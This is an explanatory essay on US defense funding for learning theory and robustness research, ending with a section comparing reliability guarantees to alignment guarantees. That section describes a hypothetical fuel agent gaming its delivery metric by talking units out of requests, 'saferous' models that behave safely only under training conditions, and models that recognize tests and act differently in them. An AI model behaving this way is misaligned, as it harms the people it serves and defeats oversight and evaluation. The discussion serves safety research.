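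One of the Navy's topics is close to AIQ. Under it, the Navy seeks a theory of large generative models, along with tools to evaluate any trained model "quickly and reliably" and to monitor it afterwards. The Navy compares this to medicine, where doctors can detect brain disorders with a battery of tests although nobody fully understands the brain. Researchers might look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany hallucination, or work out which parts of an evaluation people can leave to other AI systems. The Navy sets no numeric target and requires no outside testers, as is usual for such grants. Grants were due to start in May 2026.

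The table shows four earlier projects on learning theory or robustness. The first three are in the Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2020), and the last is in the next year's list (Department of Defense, 2021).

| Fiscal year | Office | Project | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Navy | Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning | Richard Baraniuk |
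| 2020 | Army | Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation against Adversarial Attacks | Insup Lee |
| 2020 | Air Force | Learning and Meta-Learning of Partial Differential Equations via Physics-Informed Neural Networks | George Karniadakis |
| 2021 | Army | Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams | Somesh Jha |

Lee's project overlaps with DARPA's GARD and Lifelong Learning Machines programs, so the Army was paying for theory on these subjects while those programs were running. Karniadakis's networks are trained to satisfy known physical equations as well as to fit data.

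The award lists don't include the size of each grant. According to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards*, 26 teams were to share $185 million. The department's *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021) gives $179 million for 25 teams, so the average in both years was a little over $7 million per team.

### A theory of deep learning

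Baraniuk's project at Rice University is the most direct attempt at a general theory. The university's announcement, *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020), puts the grant at $7.5 million over five years, but Kish's *Tibshirani Receives Department of Defense MURI Award* (2020) puts it at $6 million. The team has eight lead researchers at Rice, Johns Hopkins, Texas A&M, Maryland, Wisconsin, UCLA and Carnegie Mellon. Split evenly, even the higher figure is less than $190,000 a year for each researcher.

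Baraniuk said a lack of theory was holding deep learning back in fields such as the military, where predictability is crucial. He wanted principles that would let engineers predict a network's performance before they build it. The team planned to use mathematics, statistics and formal verification, with Moshe Vardi of Rice leading the verification work.

According to Baraniuk, the mathematical problem is that a single neuron is easy to understand but nobody knows how millions of them fit together. His work on this, which began before the grant, uses geometry. A ReLU neuron is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. The points where neurons switch on or off divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Inside each region no neuron switches, so the network reduces to a single linear formula.

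This gives a way to count what a network can do. If 50 neurons form a single layer with two inputs, their boundaries are 50 straight lines, which divide a plane into at most

$$1 + 50 + \frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 1{,}276$$

regions, so almost all of the $10^{15}$ on-off combinations that make verification hard can never occur in this network. The maximum rises quickly with the number of inputs, however, and with ten it is about 13 billion.

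The geometry also affects the output for untested inputs. A network has a finite number of regions, so an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually crosses the last boundary, and the output follows a straight line from then on. Suppose a network learns stopping distances for a vehicle that brakes at 5 meters per second squared, using speeds of up to 20 meters per second. The true distance is the square of the speed divided by 10, or 40 meters at 20 meters per second. If the network fits this curve closely but has no boundaries above that speed, it will predict about 120 meters at 40 meters per second, when the vehicle needs 160.

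### What one funded theorem proves

Robert Nowak, a member of Baraniuk's team, worked on the statistical side with Rahul Parhi. In 2021, with support from the MURI grant, they proved how fast a simple network's errors fall as it gets more data. They also proved that a large class of older methods must learn more slowly.

Their network has one hidden layer, with output $f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$. It learns an unknown function of $d$ inputs from $n$ noisy measurements $y_i$. Training uses weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights:

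$$\min \;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\big(v_k^2 + \lVert w_k\rVert^2\big).$$

The argument starts from the fact that doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$ while halving its outgoing weight $v_k$ leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the penalty. With an outgoing weight of 4 and an incoming weight of 1, the sum of squares divided by 2 is 8.5. With 2 and 2, it is 4. Training to reduce the penalty therefore pushes the two toward equal magnitude. When they are equal, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the product $|v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert$, which measures the neuron's strength.

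Weight decay thus limits the total strength of the neurons instead of the sum of their squared strengths. A limit on the sum of squares would favor many weak neurons over a few strong ones. For example, splitting one neuron of strength 10 into ten identical neurons of strength 1 would reduce the sum of squares from 100 to 10 but leave the total at 10. Because weight decay limits the total, the network can concentrate its neurons where the function bends.

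Parhi and Nowak assumed that the true function is a combination of such neurons with limited total strength. The average squared error then falls in proportion to $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no other method can do substantially better on every such function. Methods whose predictions are linear in the measurements, including many kernel methods, can do no better than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. The table shows how much more data each needs to cut its error to a tenth, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

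| Inputs ($d$) | Network | Best linear method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times | 22 times |
| 10 | 59 times | 22,000 times |
| 100 | 94 times | $2 \times 10^{34}$ times |

The theorem explains well why a network can learn some functions of many variables when older methods fail, but it is much weaker as a guarantee for a particular system. It assumes that training finds the best possible weights and that the inputs in use resemble those in the data. It also requires the function being learned to belong to a certain class, and nobody can check whether the function that separates trucks from buses does. Finally, it gives the rate at which the error falls but no usable figure for the error at any given $n$.

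### Fundamental Limits of Learning and AI Exploration

DARPA asked for a general theory of learning four years before the Navy made its grant. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants to teach machines how to learn* (2016) describes an effort called Fundamental Limits of Learning, or Fun LoL. It sought a mathematical framework relating data, tasks, resources and performance, and then a way to use it to characterize existing methods. The program manager, Reza Ghanadan, gave the example of a machine that plays Go: if the rules changed slightly, programmers would have to start again with tens of millions of moves. The 2016 notice was a request for information, which invites ideas without funding them. It is unclear how much research DARPA later funded under that name.

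Two years later, in July 2018, DARPA launched AI Exploration, a faster way to fund ideas. In September it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programs over several years. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes AI Exploration as a key component of the campaign. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) describes the process as follows.

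1. DARPA publishes a topic and accepts proposals for at least 30 days.
2. It makes awards within 90 days, under flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual procurement rules.
3. The team carries out a feasibility study, which takes three to nine months.
4. If the study goes well and money is available, DARPA can pay for a proof of concept, which takes another nine to fifteen months.

The two stages together can last at most about 18 months and cost at most $1 million, including any contribution from the team. That is about $670,000 a year, less than half the annual budget of a large MURI grant, but one small group may have the whole amount. DARPA pays fixed sums when the team completes agreed milestones.

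Some topics had little to do with theory. DARPA's *Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO)*, for example, was categorized as AI applications. Geometries of Learning was much closer to Baraniuk's project. It called for research on the geometry of natural images, of the functions that a network uses to turn images into decisions, and of how those functions change during training.

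AI Exploration may have ended. The latest general announcement that is easy to find, SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), opened in December 2024 and closed a year later. DARPA still aimed to make awards within 90 days, and OrangeSlices AI quotes a warning that the agency could end negotiations that missed the deadline. DARPA now lists the AI Next campaign as complete.

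### DIAL

*DARPA Sets Up Fast Track for Third Wave AI* (Feldman, 2018) reports that DARPA based AI Exploration on an older fast-track scheme called Disruptioneering. DIAL, short for Mathematics for the Discovery of Algorithms and Architectures, is a "Disruption Opportunity" under Disruptioneering from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, which held an information session for bidders in March 2024.

DIAL concerns the discovery of numerical algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers use to simulate airflow, design materials or manage supply chains. According to DARPA's *DIAL* page, existing methods can discover algorithms for particular problems, but the results don't carry over directly to similar ones, such as the same problem with a different shape or equation. DIAL is not a program on guarantees for learned systems, but the Harvard work fits it because a transformer that learns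 from examples in its prompt has in effect acquired an algorithm, and the formula predicts how well that algorithm works on new tasks.

DARPA reported DIAL's results in August 2026 in *SPEED DIAL*, its call for a follow-on project. One result was that transformers had rediscovered the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking objects with noisy sensors. The filter averages its own prediction with each new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. For example, it might predict that a truck is 100 meters away, with a variance of 4, while a sensor with a variance of 8 measures 106 meters. The measurement gets a weight of 4/(4+8), or one-third, so the new estimate is 102 meters.

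The Kalman filter is optimal if the motion is linear and the noise follows a bell curve of known width. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants* (2025), which DARPA cites in the call, tested an automated search run partly by a language model. The search found nearly optimal solutions when the filter's assumptions held, and readable alternatives that beat the filter when they did not. The second result is more interesting because the language model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of the Kalman filter.

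DARPA also cites solvers that needed 6.35 times fewer iterations on complex acoustic and sonar problems. They may not be 6.35 times faster, though, because each iteration may take longer.

### What long and short awards produce

Long grants seem more likely to produce theorems, and short ones software. A team can more safely promise working code by month nine than a proof, and a payment schedule with fixed milestones favors work that a team can be sure of delivering on time. The DIAL follow-on is an extreme case. Its two-year plan requires a library of at least five algorithms by month 8, and a demonstration by month 14 in which people who are not algorithm experts improve computational efficiency by more than 10 percent.

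The cases here fit that expectation only partly. Two DARPA efforts with short phases funded the Harvard formula, which is as theoretical as anything from the MURI project. Parhi and Nowak finished their theorem less than two years into a five-year grant. Both groups built on earlier work, and theorists usually combine several grants, so it is hard to credit a result to one award or to its length.

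DARPA's older programs also suggest that a numeric target can lead to useful theory. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes a 1971 program that gave researchers five years to build a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10 percent semantic errors. DARPA did not specify a method, and one team at Carnegie Mellon University used hidden Markov models, a type of probability model that researchers then used for decades.

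A program manager can also pay for work that doesn't fit the plan. Daphne Koller recalls in the same article that David Gunning, who later created the Explainable AI program, funded her research on probability in a program focused mostly on logic. The research went well enough that DARPA wrote probabilistic methods into the next program. These success stories come from a history of DARPA's impact, so they don't show how often such funding succeeds.

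The main advantage of a five-year grant may be continuity. Eighteen months is enough to test an existing idea, but the longer grant can support a doctoral student from start to finish and let the team follow an unexpected result without renegotiating its milestones.

### Funding changes in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense announced $221 million in MURI awards for fiscal 2024. The $170 million planned for 2026 is 23 percent less, but it was an estimate that depended on later appropriations, so funding may not have fallen by that much.

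In May 2025, Hegseth also ordered a 15 percent cap on the overhead that universities can charge to defense grants. Overhead pays for buildings, administration and other shared costs, and many research universities charge more than 50 percent. A federal court blocked the cap the following month.

The Office of Naval Research continued to make smaller grants in 2026, with new awards to early-career professors that were typically $750,000 over three years. The services also opened a fiscal 2027 competition for research equipment, with $28 million available if Congress approves the funding, according to NJIT's *Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)*.

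DARPA kept adding short awards and made them larger. A Disruption Opportunity on high-assurance AI, described by FedOps, offers up to $2 million for a feasibility study and a proof of concept, twice the original limit for AI Exploration. DARPA offers the same amount for the first phase of MATHBAC, which covers the mathematics of AI agents that make scientific discoveries.

The largest change may be AI Forge, which DARPA is planning with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NSF says the program aims to make AI much more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) proposes university projects that last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. They would cover interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (keeping a system within limits even if it works against its operators).

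Eight leading AI companies helped government officials choose the program's problems, whereas the service offices write the topics for MURI grants. Universities would share the results with the companies and agencies involved, preferably under open-source licenses. DARPA expects to limit key researchers to US citizens and permanent residents, which could exclude many people who work on learning theory. In June 2026 the program was still at the request-for-information stage, which Fundamental Limits of Learning had reached ten years earlier.

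## Whether defense money pushed learning theory toward the worst case

A funder can influence which questions researchers ask as well as how quickly they answer them. The steering claim is that armed forces drew theorists toward guarantees that hold for every possible input, and away from the study of typical behavior, because armed forces face adversaries. If this happened, it left less time for other research. A theorist who spends five years on tiny changes to pixels is not studying how fog reduces a detector's accuracy, which matters more to most civilian users.

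Defense agencies certainly paid for worst-case research, but that alone doesn't show that their money pushed learning theory in that direction. If it did, the money should have arrived before the research, and influential papers should acknowledge it. The agencies should also have asked for worst-case results in their solicitations, and researchers who won grants should have changed subject afterwards.

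### What the solicitations asked for

GARD's 2019 solicitation is the best support for the claim. In it, DARPA excluded work on resistance to general noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. The claim attributes this same reasoning to a military funder.

The armed services used similar language in their calls for university research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes a 2020 topic for MURI grants, "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning", in which the services warned that tiny perturbations easily defeat deep learning. In a topic from the following year, the services noted that deep learning provides few guarantees about behavior.

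The rest of GARD's solicitation fits the claim less well. DARPA described a "rapidly proliferating field of research" and suggested Mądry's adversarial training as the baseline to beat, so it was joining work already under way. It called attackers with unlimited resources unrealistic and wanted bounds that depend on the threat and the resources available. Even the numeric targets were statistical, since they referred to the 90th percentile of scores over random samples of inputs.

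Explainable AI, Lifelong Learning Machines and TrojAI were not aimed at worst-case guarantees. AIQ is the most mathematical of the six main programs, but in it DARPA asks for accurate predictions of test scores rather than worst-case guarantees. If facing an adversary reliably made funders want worst-case theory, we would expect DARPA to have asked for it in AIQ.

### Who paid for eight influential papers

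Nobody seems to have published a count of who funded the leading papers on robustness, but the acknowledgments of eight well-known ones allow a small count. Three were mentioned earlier: Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training, Cohen and colleagues on randomized smoothing, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

The other five are older. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an input could fool every deep network they studied. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast way to find such changes in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed an attack that alters only a few pixels in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating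 the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter calculated an outer limit on what a network can output after any allowed change, and trained the network to keep the right label within that limit.

| Paper | Year | Contribution | Funders acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | Discovery | None named |
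| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | 2014 | Fast attack, early defense | None named |
| *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* | 2015 | Attack | Army Research Laboratory |
| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | 2016 | Attack | Air Force (MURI), Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, Hewlett Foundation |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | Defense | NSF, Google, Sloan Foundation |
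| *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* | 2017 | Certificate | DARPA |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | Certificate | Bosch |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 2020 | Attack | DARPA, IARPA, NSF, Google, Open Philanthropy, Swiss and German public funders |

Four of the eight papers credit defense or intelligence money. That is a large share, but the sample is small and hand-picked, and replacing two papers could change the share to anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters.

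Three of the four defense-funded papers present attacks, and only Wong and Kolter's proves a guarantee. The min-max formulation and randomized smoothing, which much of the later theory builds on, came from researchers who credited civilian and corporate funders. An attack can create demand for a worst-case theorem, but it isn't one itself. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defense that had withstood earlier attacks. The Army then helped pay for *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), an attempt to improve that defense, so one military service was funding work to strengthen it while another was funding attacks on it.

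The award numbers provide some evidence on timing, because two of their digits give the fiscal year. The Air Force award that Carlini and Wagner credit dates from fiscal 2012, and the Army agreement behind the 2015 paper dates from fiscal 2013. Both are older than the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which appeared in December 2013, so neither award can have been a response to that discovery. The Army's agreement was for research on cybersecurity, where people had studied attacks on spam filters and other simple classifiers for years. This suggests a weaker version of the claim, that the services supported security researchers, who habitually think about opponents, and that some of them then turned to deep learning.

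There is little sign that researchers changed subjects when defense money arrived. Aleksander Mądry, who credited no defense money in 2017, had a DARPA contract by 2020 and was still working on robustness. Kolter had DARPA money for his work on certificates in 2017, and he was still working on them two years later, when he co-wrote a smoothing paper that lists only Bosch as a funder.

Acknowledgments can understate a funder's influence, and they can also overstate it, because they record who paid and not who chose the question. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) credits German public funders and an IARPA contract that *On Adaptive Attacks* also lists. The contract seems to belong to MICrONS, a program that studied the brain's cortex to improve machine learning, so IARPA probably did not ask for research on adversarial examples.

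Publication credits can also leave out defense money. CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense ST Publication Collaborations* used them to trace military research, but warned that they reveal only a "sliver" of it. Universities share buildings, staff and students across grants. Carnegie Mellon, where Cohen and Kolter worked, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense, according to Widder and colleagues.

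### Worst-case analysis before deep learning

Theorists had their own reasons to study the worst case long before anyone designed inputs to make neural networks fail. In papers from 1939 and 1945, which Mądry and colleagues cite, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose greatest possible expected loss is smallest.

Suppose one detector misses 2 percent of vehicles in the open and 50 percent under camouflage netting, while another misses 10 percent in either case. Wald's rule selects the second, because its worst miss rate is only 10 percent. The first is better on average unless more than one vehicle in six is under netting. A statistician who doesn't know the share under netting has a reason to prefer the second detector even if there is no enemy.

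Statistical learning theory uses the worst case in another sense. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked in Moscow, proved around 1970 that test and training results can be close for every model in a suitable class at once, whatever distribution the data come from. For a class of $N$ models the simplest version is

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

which holds for all $N$ models together with probability at least $1-\beta$. With 3,000 examples, a million candidate models and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 5.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a single model fixed in advance. The bound covers the worst distribution and the worst choice of model, but $R$ is still an average over inputs. Learning theorists were therefore already used to worst-case reasoning, and the new step was to apply it to individual inputs.

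Control engineers had taken a similar step by the 1980s. In robust control, they design a controller that keeps a machine stable however it differs from their model, provided the difference is within a stated bound. An airliner needs one as much as a fighter does, because no model of either is exact.

Szegedy and colleagues connected this kind of reasoning to deep networks in the paper that announced the problem. They calculated a limit $L_k$ on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The whole network can then magnify a change by at most

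$$L = \prod_k L_k.$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", a paper led by Google, derived limits on how much each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input. It pointed out that small limits guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, and suggested penalizing large ones during training. For the image classifier it analyzed, the eight listed limits multiply to about 800,000, so the bound guaranteed nothing useful. But the paper already contained the idea behind later Lipschitz certificates.

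Ideas that predate DARPA's recent programs may still have been shaped by military needs. Wald worked on military problems during the Second World War, and control theory has long had aerospace customers. The older history counts against the claim that DARPA's recent programs turned theorists toward the worst case, but it is much weaker evidence about whether defense money helped turn them that way over the previous 80 years.

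### Civilian and corporate money for the same work

Other funders were active before GARD began. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that Google Brain ran in 2017 to speed up research on attacks and defenses. The organizers and entrants who wrote it came from Google, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Sony and elsewhere. In October 2018, just over three months before DARPA announced GARD, NSF (2018) presented a new Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning as the leading award in a $78.2 million portfolio on cybersecurity and privacy.

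Civilian and military funders often supported the same papers. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* and *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* both credit GARD and the NSF. NASA and the NSF supported the Stanford proof about a taxiing aircraft, which is as clear an example of worst-case analysis as anything from Assured Autonomy.

Much of the field is also beyond the Pentagon's reach. ETO's *adversarial machine learning*, a page of publication statistics, attributes 27 percent of English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024 to authors at Chinese organizations and 18 percent to authors at American ones. American output fell by 9 percent over the period, which largely coincided with GARD, while Chinese output doubled. These figures include attacks and applications as well as theory, and China's military may influence research there. Still,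 they are hard to reconcile with the idea that DARPA's money was the main reason researchers took up the subject.

### What historians and sociologists have found

Scholars have debated similar questions about physics for decades, and the military's share of funding there was far larger. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's figures that the military provided 96 percent of funds for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Forman argued that this money turned physicists toward devices and techniques. Stuart Leslie went further and wrote in a 1993 book on MIT and Stanford that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science" (the blog post *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) discusses the book).

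Joan Bromberg tested the argument in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) by reading the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, which others had cited as prime examples of distortion. She found that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental questions simultaneously. Her method gives better evidence of cause than a budget table, because it shows what individuals did with the money. Scientists also influenced the state. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, describes defense agencies as the principal patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and says civilian scientists became deeply involved in advising the government.

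The closest study for AI is by Widder and colleagues. They downloaded 46,175 federal grant solicitations, kept 7,187 documents that the Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023, and used keyword search and a topic model to choose which to read closely. They argue that funders and researchers enlist each other. Even in calls for "blue sky" research, the department asks for relevance to national security, which gives applicants a reason to think about military problems. But the department also follows academic fashion, adding techniques to its calls after they have become prominent in research. One MURI topic in 2024 was entirely about generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014.

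Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative, and they did not set out to compare worst-case with average-case research. Solicitations also show only what an agency hoped to buy, not whether a theorist who won a grant did anything differently. The paper does mention earlier research by Gururaja and others, who found that the Department of Defense changed the study of language processing when it moved from patient funding to an emphasis on benchmarks. Most benchmarks report average scores, so in this case defense money pushed researchers toward typical performance, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

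### Steering or following

These programs almost certainly did not create the interest in worst-case guarantees. The main ideas came before the programs, several of them from people without defense money, and DARPA built GARD around those ideas.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Defense agencies probably made the field larger than it would otherwise have been, gave it common tools, and helped security researchers keep working on attacks. But they were one of several groups of funders. A robustness researcher in 2019 could seek funding from the NSF, Google or Bosch, whereas a physicist in 1954 who wanted to avoid military money had almost nowhere else to go.

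The least supported part of the claim is that theorists moved away from studying typical behavior. Defense money also paid for the Harvard formula for average error on new tasks, and for Parhi and Nowak's theorem about how fast a network's average error falls. Their theorem does take the worst case over possible true functions, as statisticians have done since Wald. The evidence here doesn't show what robustness researchers would have studied without the grants.

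Researchers could help settle this by comparing what teams that narrowly won GARD awards published before and after 2019 with what teams that narrowly lost published. If the winners moved toward worst-case results and the losers did not, that would be good evidence of steering. If both groups kept working on robustness, the grants mostly paid for research that would have happened anyway. DARPA has the rankings but does not normally publish losing proposals, so outsiders would need its help to do this.

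## Reliability guarantees and alignment guarantees

Suppose the Army trains an AI agent to plan fuel deliveries. The specification requires at least 95 percent of requested deliveries to arrive on time, and the agent meets it in all 3,000 simulated campaigns. In real use, the agent can also message the units it supplies, and it starts persuading remote units to withdraw requests that it would probably fill late. A withdrawn request doesn't count as late, so the agent still meets its specification while some units run out of fuel.

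The commanders wanted every unit to have fuel, but the agent had learned to protect its delivery record. Both aims produced the same plans in the simulator because simulated units never withdrew a request. An ordinary reliability failure is easier to notice. If the agent underestimates how much snow slows the trucks and a fifth of deliveries arrive late, anyone who checks the delivery times can see that it missed its specification.

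An alignment guarantee is a claim that a system pursues what its principals (the people it acts for) intend, including in situations where nobody specified or tested its behavior.

| Part | Reliability guarantee | Alignment guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Property | At least 95 percent of requested deliveries arrive on time | The agent pursues what its commanders intend |
| Inputs | Campaigns like the simulated ones | Any situation the agent meets |
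| Confidence | Calculable from the number of trials | No accepted way to calculate it |
| Assumptions | The trials resemble real campaigns | The evidence distinguishes the intended aim from others that fit the same behavior |

Engineers can cover snow by widening the set of inputs and keeping the property the same, but to stop the agent from discouraging requests, they have to change the property, for instance by counting withdrawn requests as late. An alignment guarantee would have to cover omissions nobody noticed as well as ones like this that somebody did, so its property can't simply be a longer list of required behaviors.

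### How reliability research helps

Both kinds of failure become more likely when conditions change. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a novel situation may have a wrong model of the world or follow a reward that no longer matches what people want. In a new country, the fuel agent could misjudge the roads or find new ways to improve its record at the units' expense. A theory that predicted how learned systems behave in new conditions would help with both problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a rigorous theory of generalization might let testers extrapolate from a limited set of tests to a broader one, which is also AIQ's goal.

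The *Golden Handcuffs* proposal uses one mechanism against both dangers. Its idealized agent can never rule out that something it has not seen before will bring an extremely bad reward, $-L$, from then on. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1, $L$ is 1,000, and the agent assigns a 1 percent chance to a new plan triggering the bad reward. The plan's expected reward is then about −9, which is below the agent's threshold of −1, so the agent hands control to a mentor.

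Reliability can also reduce how much alignment a task requires. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that trusting an agent with every problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but that delegating in one context can be right even if the agent is significantly misaligned. Suppose a human planner makes a harmful mistake in 20 percent of plans and the agent in 5 percent. The agent also puts its own record first in 2 percent of plans, which does three times the harm of an ordinary mistake each time. Its average harm per plan is equivalent to $0.05 + 0.02 \times 3 = 0.11$ ordinary mistakes, about half the human's. If the agent had wider powers and could do 100 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, its average would be 2.05, and the human would be a much better choice.

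### "Saferous" answers

The strongest reason to think that reliability research is not enough is that training data can't distinguish safe behavior from behavior that is safe only under training conditions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while a condition $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. $E$ can be any condition that holds throughout training but not in use. Developers who train a model on safe answers have also trained it on saferous answers, because the two are identical as long as $E$ holds. For the fuel agent, $E$ could be that no unit ever withdraws a request.

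The example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and the mathematics behind it is simple. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It knows that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8 and 11 becomes 11. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which turns 0 into 0. But

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits the same three facts and turns 0 into 9. In all, $19^{16}$ rules fit, and they split exactly evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0.

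More tests under condition $E$ don't help distinguish a saferous model from a safe one. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass 3,000 independent trials about once in 12 trillion attempts, so a clean record practically rules out that failure rate. But a saferous model would pass every trial, just as a safe one would. An evaluator who thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the model was saferous should still think so afterward.

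But two rules can fit the data equally well without being equally likely, as Ebtekar and colleagues agree. They argue that a good learner has to favor some rules before it sees any data, and that the best general preference is for short programs that draw on information already available. A saferous rule will often be longer, because it has to include $E$ and a second kind of behavior. This is a good reason not to assume that every safe-looking model is secretly dangerous.

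However, the evidence that real networks share this preference is still preliminary, and the preference doesn't always favor safety, since "keep a good delivery record" may be as simple a rule as "keep the units in fuel". Ebtekar and colleagues note that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work by making some such condition false, so the problem already arises in practice.

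Developers can vary a condition once they have thought of it, for example by adding simulated units that withdraw requests. Each change removes one possible $E$. They can only imitate changes to some conditions, such as the agent never having controlled real fuel.

A different approach is to limit what training can produce. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a system whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions in use. Under the paper's assumptions,

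$$\Pr[\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}] \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar loss, under a reference distribution. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share is one in a million and training can multiply it by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. The bound addresses the right problem, because a training score can't distinguish between predictors with the same loss. But using the bound requires establishing both numbers for a real network.

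### Models that recognize tests

One possible $E$ is that somebody is testing the model. Every statistical guarantee from test data assumes that behavior in the test represents behavior in use. If a model can distinguish testing from use and behaves differently in each, a random sample of realistic questions is not enough, because the test itself affects the answers.

Suppose a model recognizes 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise fails 10 percent of the time, including in real use. It will fail in only 0.1 percent of test trials, so a clean record of 3,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 10 percent in use. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate in use to 0.1 percent, testers would need 300,000 clean trials, and they would also have to know how often the model recognizes a test. If it always does, no number of trials is enough, because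 the tests would contain nothing that triggers the bad behavior, as with an ordinary test set and a planted backdoor.

Dalrymple and colleagues list this possibility as a limit of testing, since a system might detect input features that occur only in the test environment. Recognizing a test is not misconduct, and it may not change how a model behaves. But good scores are weaker evidence of good behavior in deployment if the model may have recognized the tests.

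The problem also limits AIQ's methods for predicting benchmark scores, because even a perfect prediction would describe only the model's behavior in tests.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid relying on a system's aims by proving things about the effects of its actions. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. For the fuel agent, it would include roads, weather, fuel consumption and how units respond to messages.
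- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For example, the probability that any unit runs out of fuel in a month must be below one in 10,000.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

If the verifier has to approve every plan, an agent that optimizes only its delivery record gains nothing by discouraging requests, because the specification is about fuel in the tanks. The guarantee holds whatever the agent's goal is, so a reliability guarantee about outcomes in effect replaces an alignment guarantee about aims.

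One objection is that the world model may be wrong. The bound for distribution shift applies here too, with the world model in place of the test conditions. If the verifier proves a limit of 0.01 percent and the total variation distance between model and world is 0.01, the guaranteed limit is 1.01 percent, nearly all of it from the possible error in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include more possible outcomes than will really occur, and that a verifier can use several models at once. Such caution helps with known uncertainties such as the weather, but less with an effect that nobody thought to include.

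The specification is just as difficult. Engineers already struggle to define a runway in pixels, and "harm" is a much broader concept. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to formalize, but they point to theoretical definitions of harm and causation, and suggest that harm could be defined separately for each context. Defining it by context is more convincing, but it can still leave some harms out. For example, a limit on empty fuel tanks is easy to write down, but a plan could satisfy it by exhausting the drivers to keep every tank full.

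They also argue that testing alone is not enough. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports more research into theory, but bridge builders had a specification everyone agreed on.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

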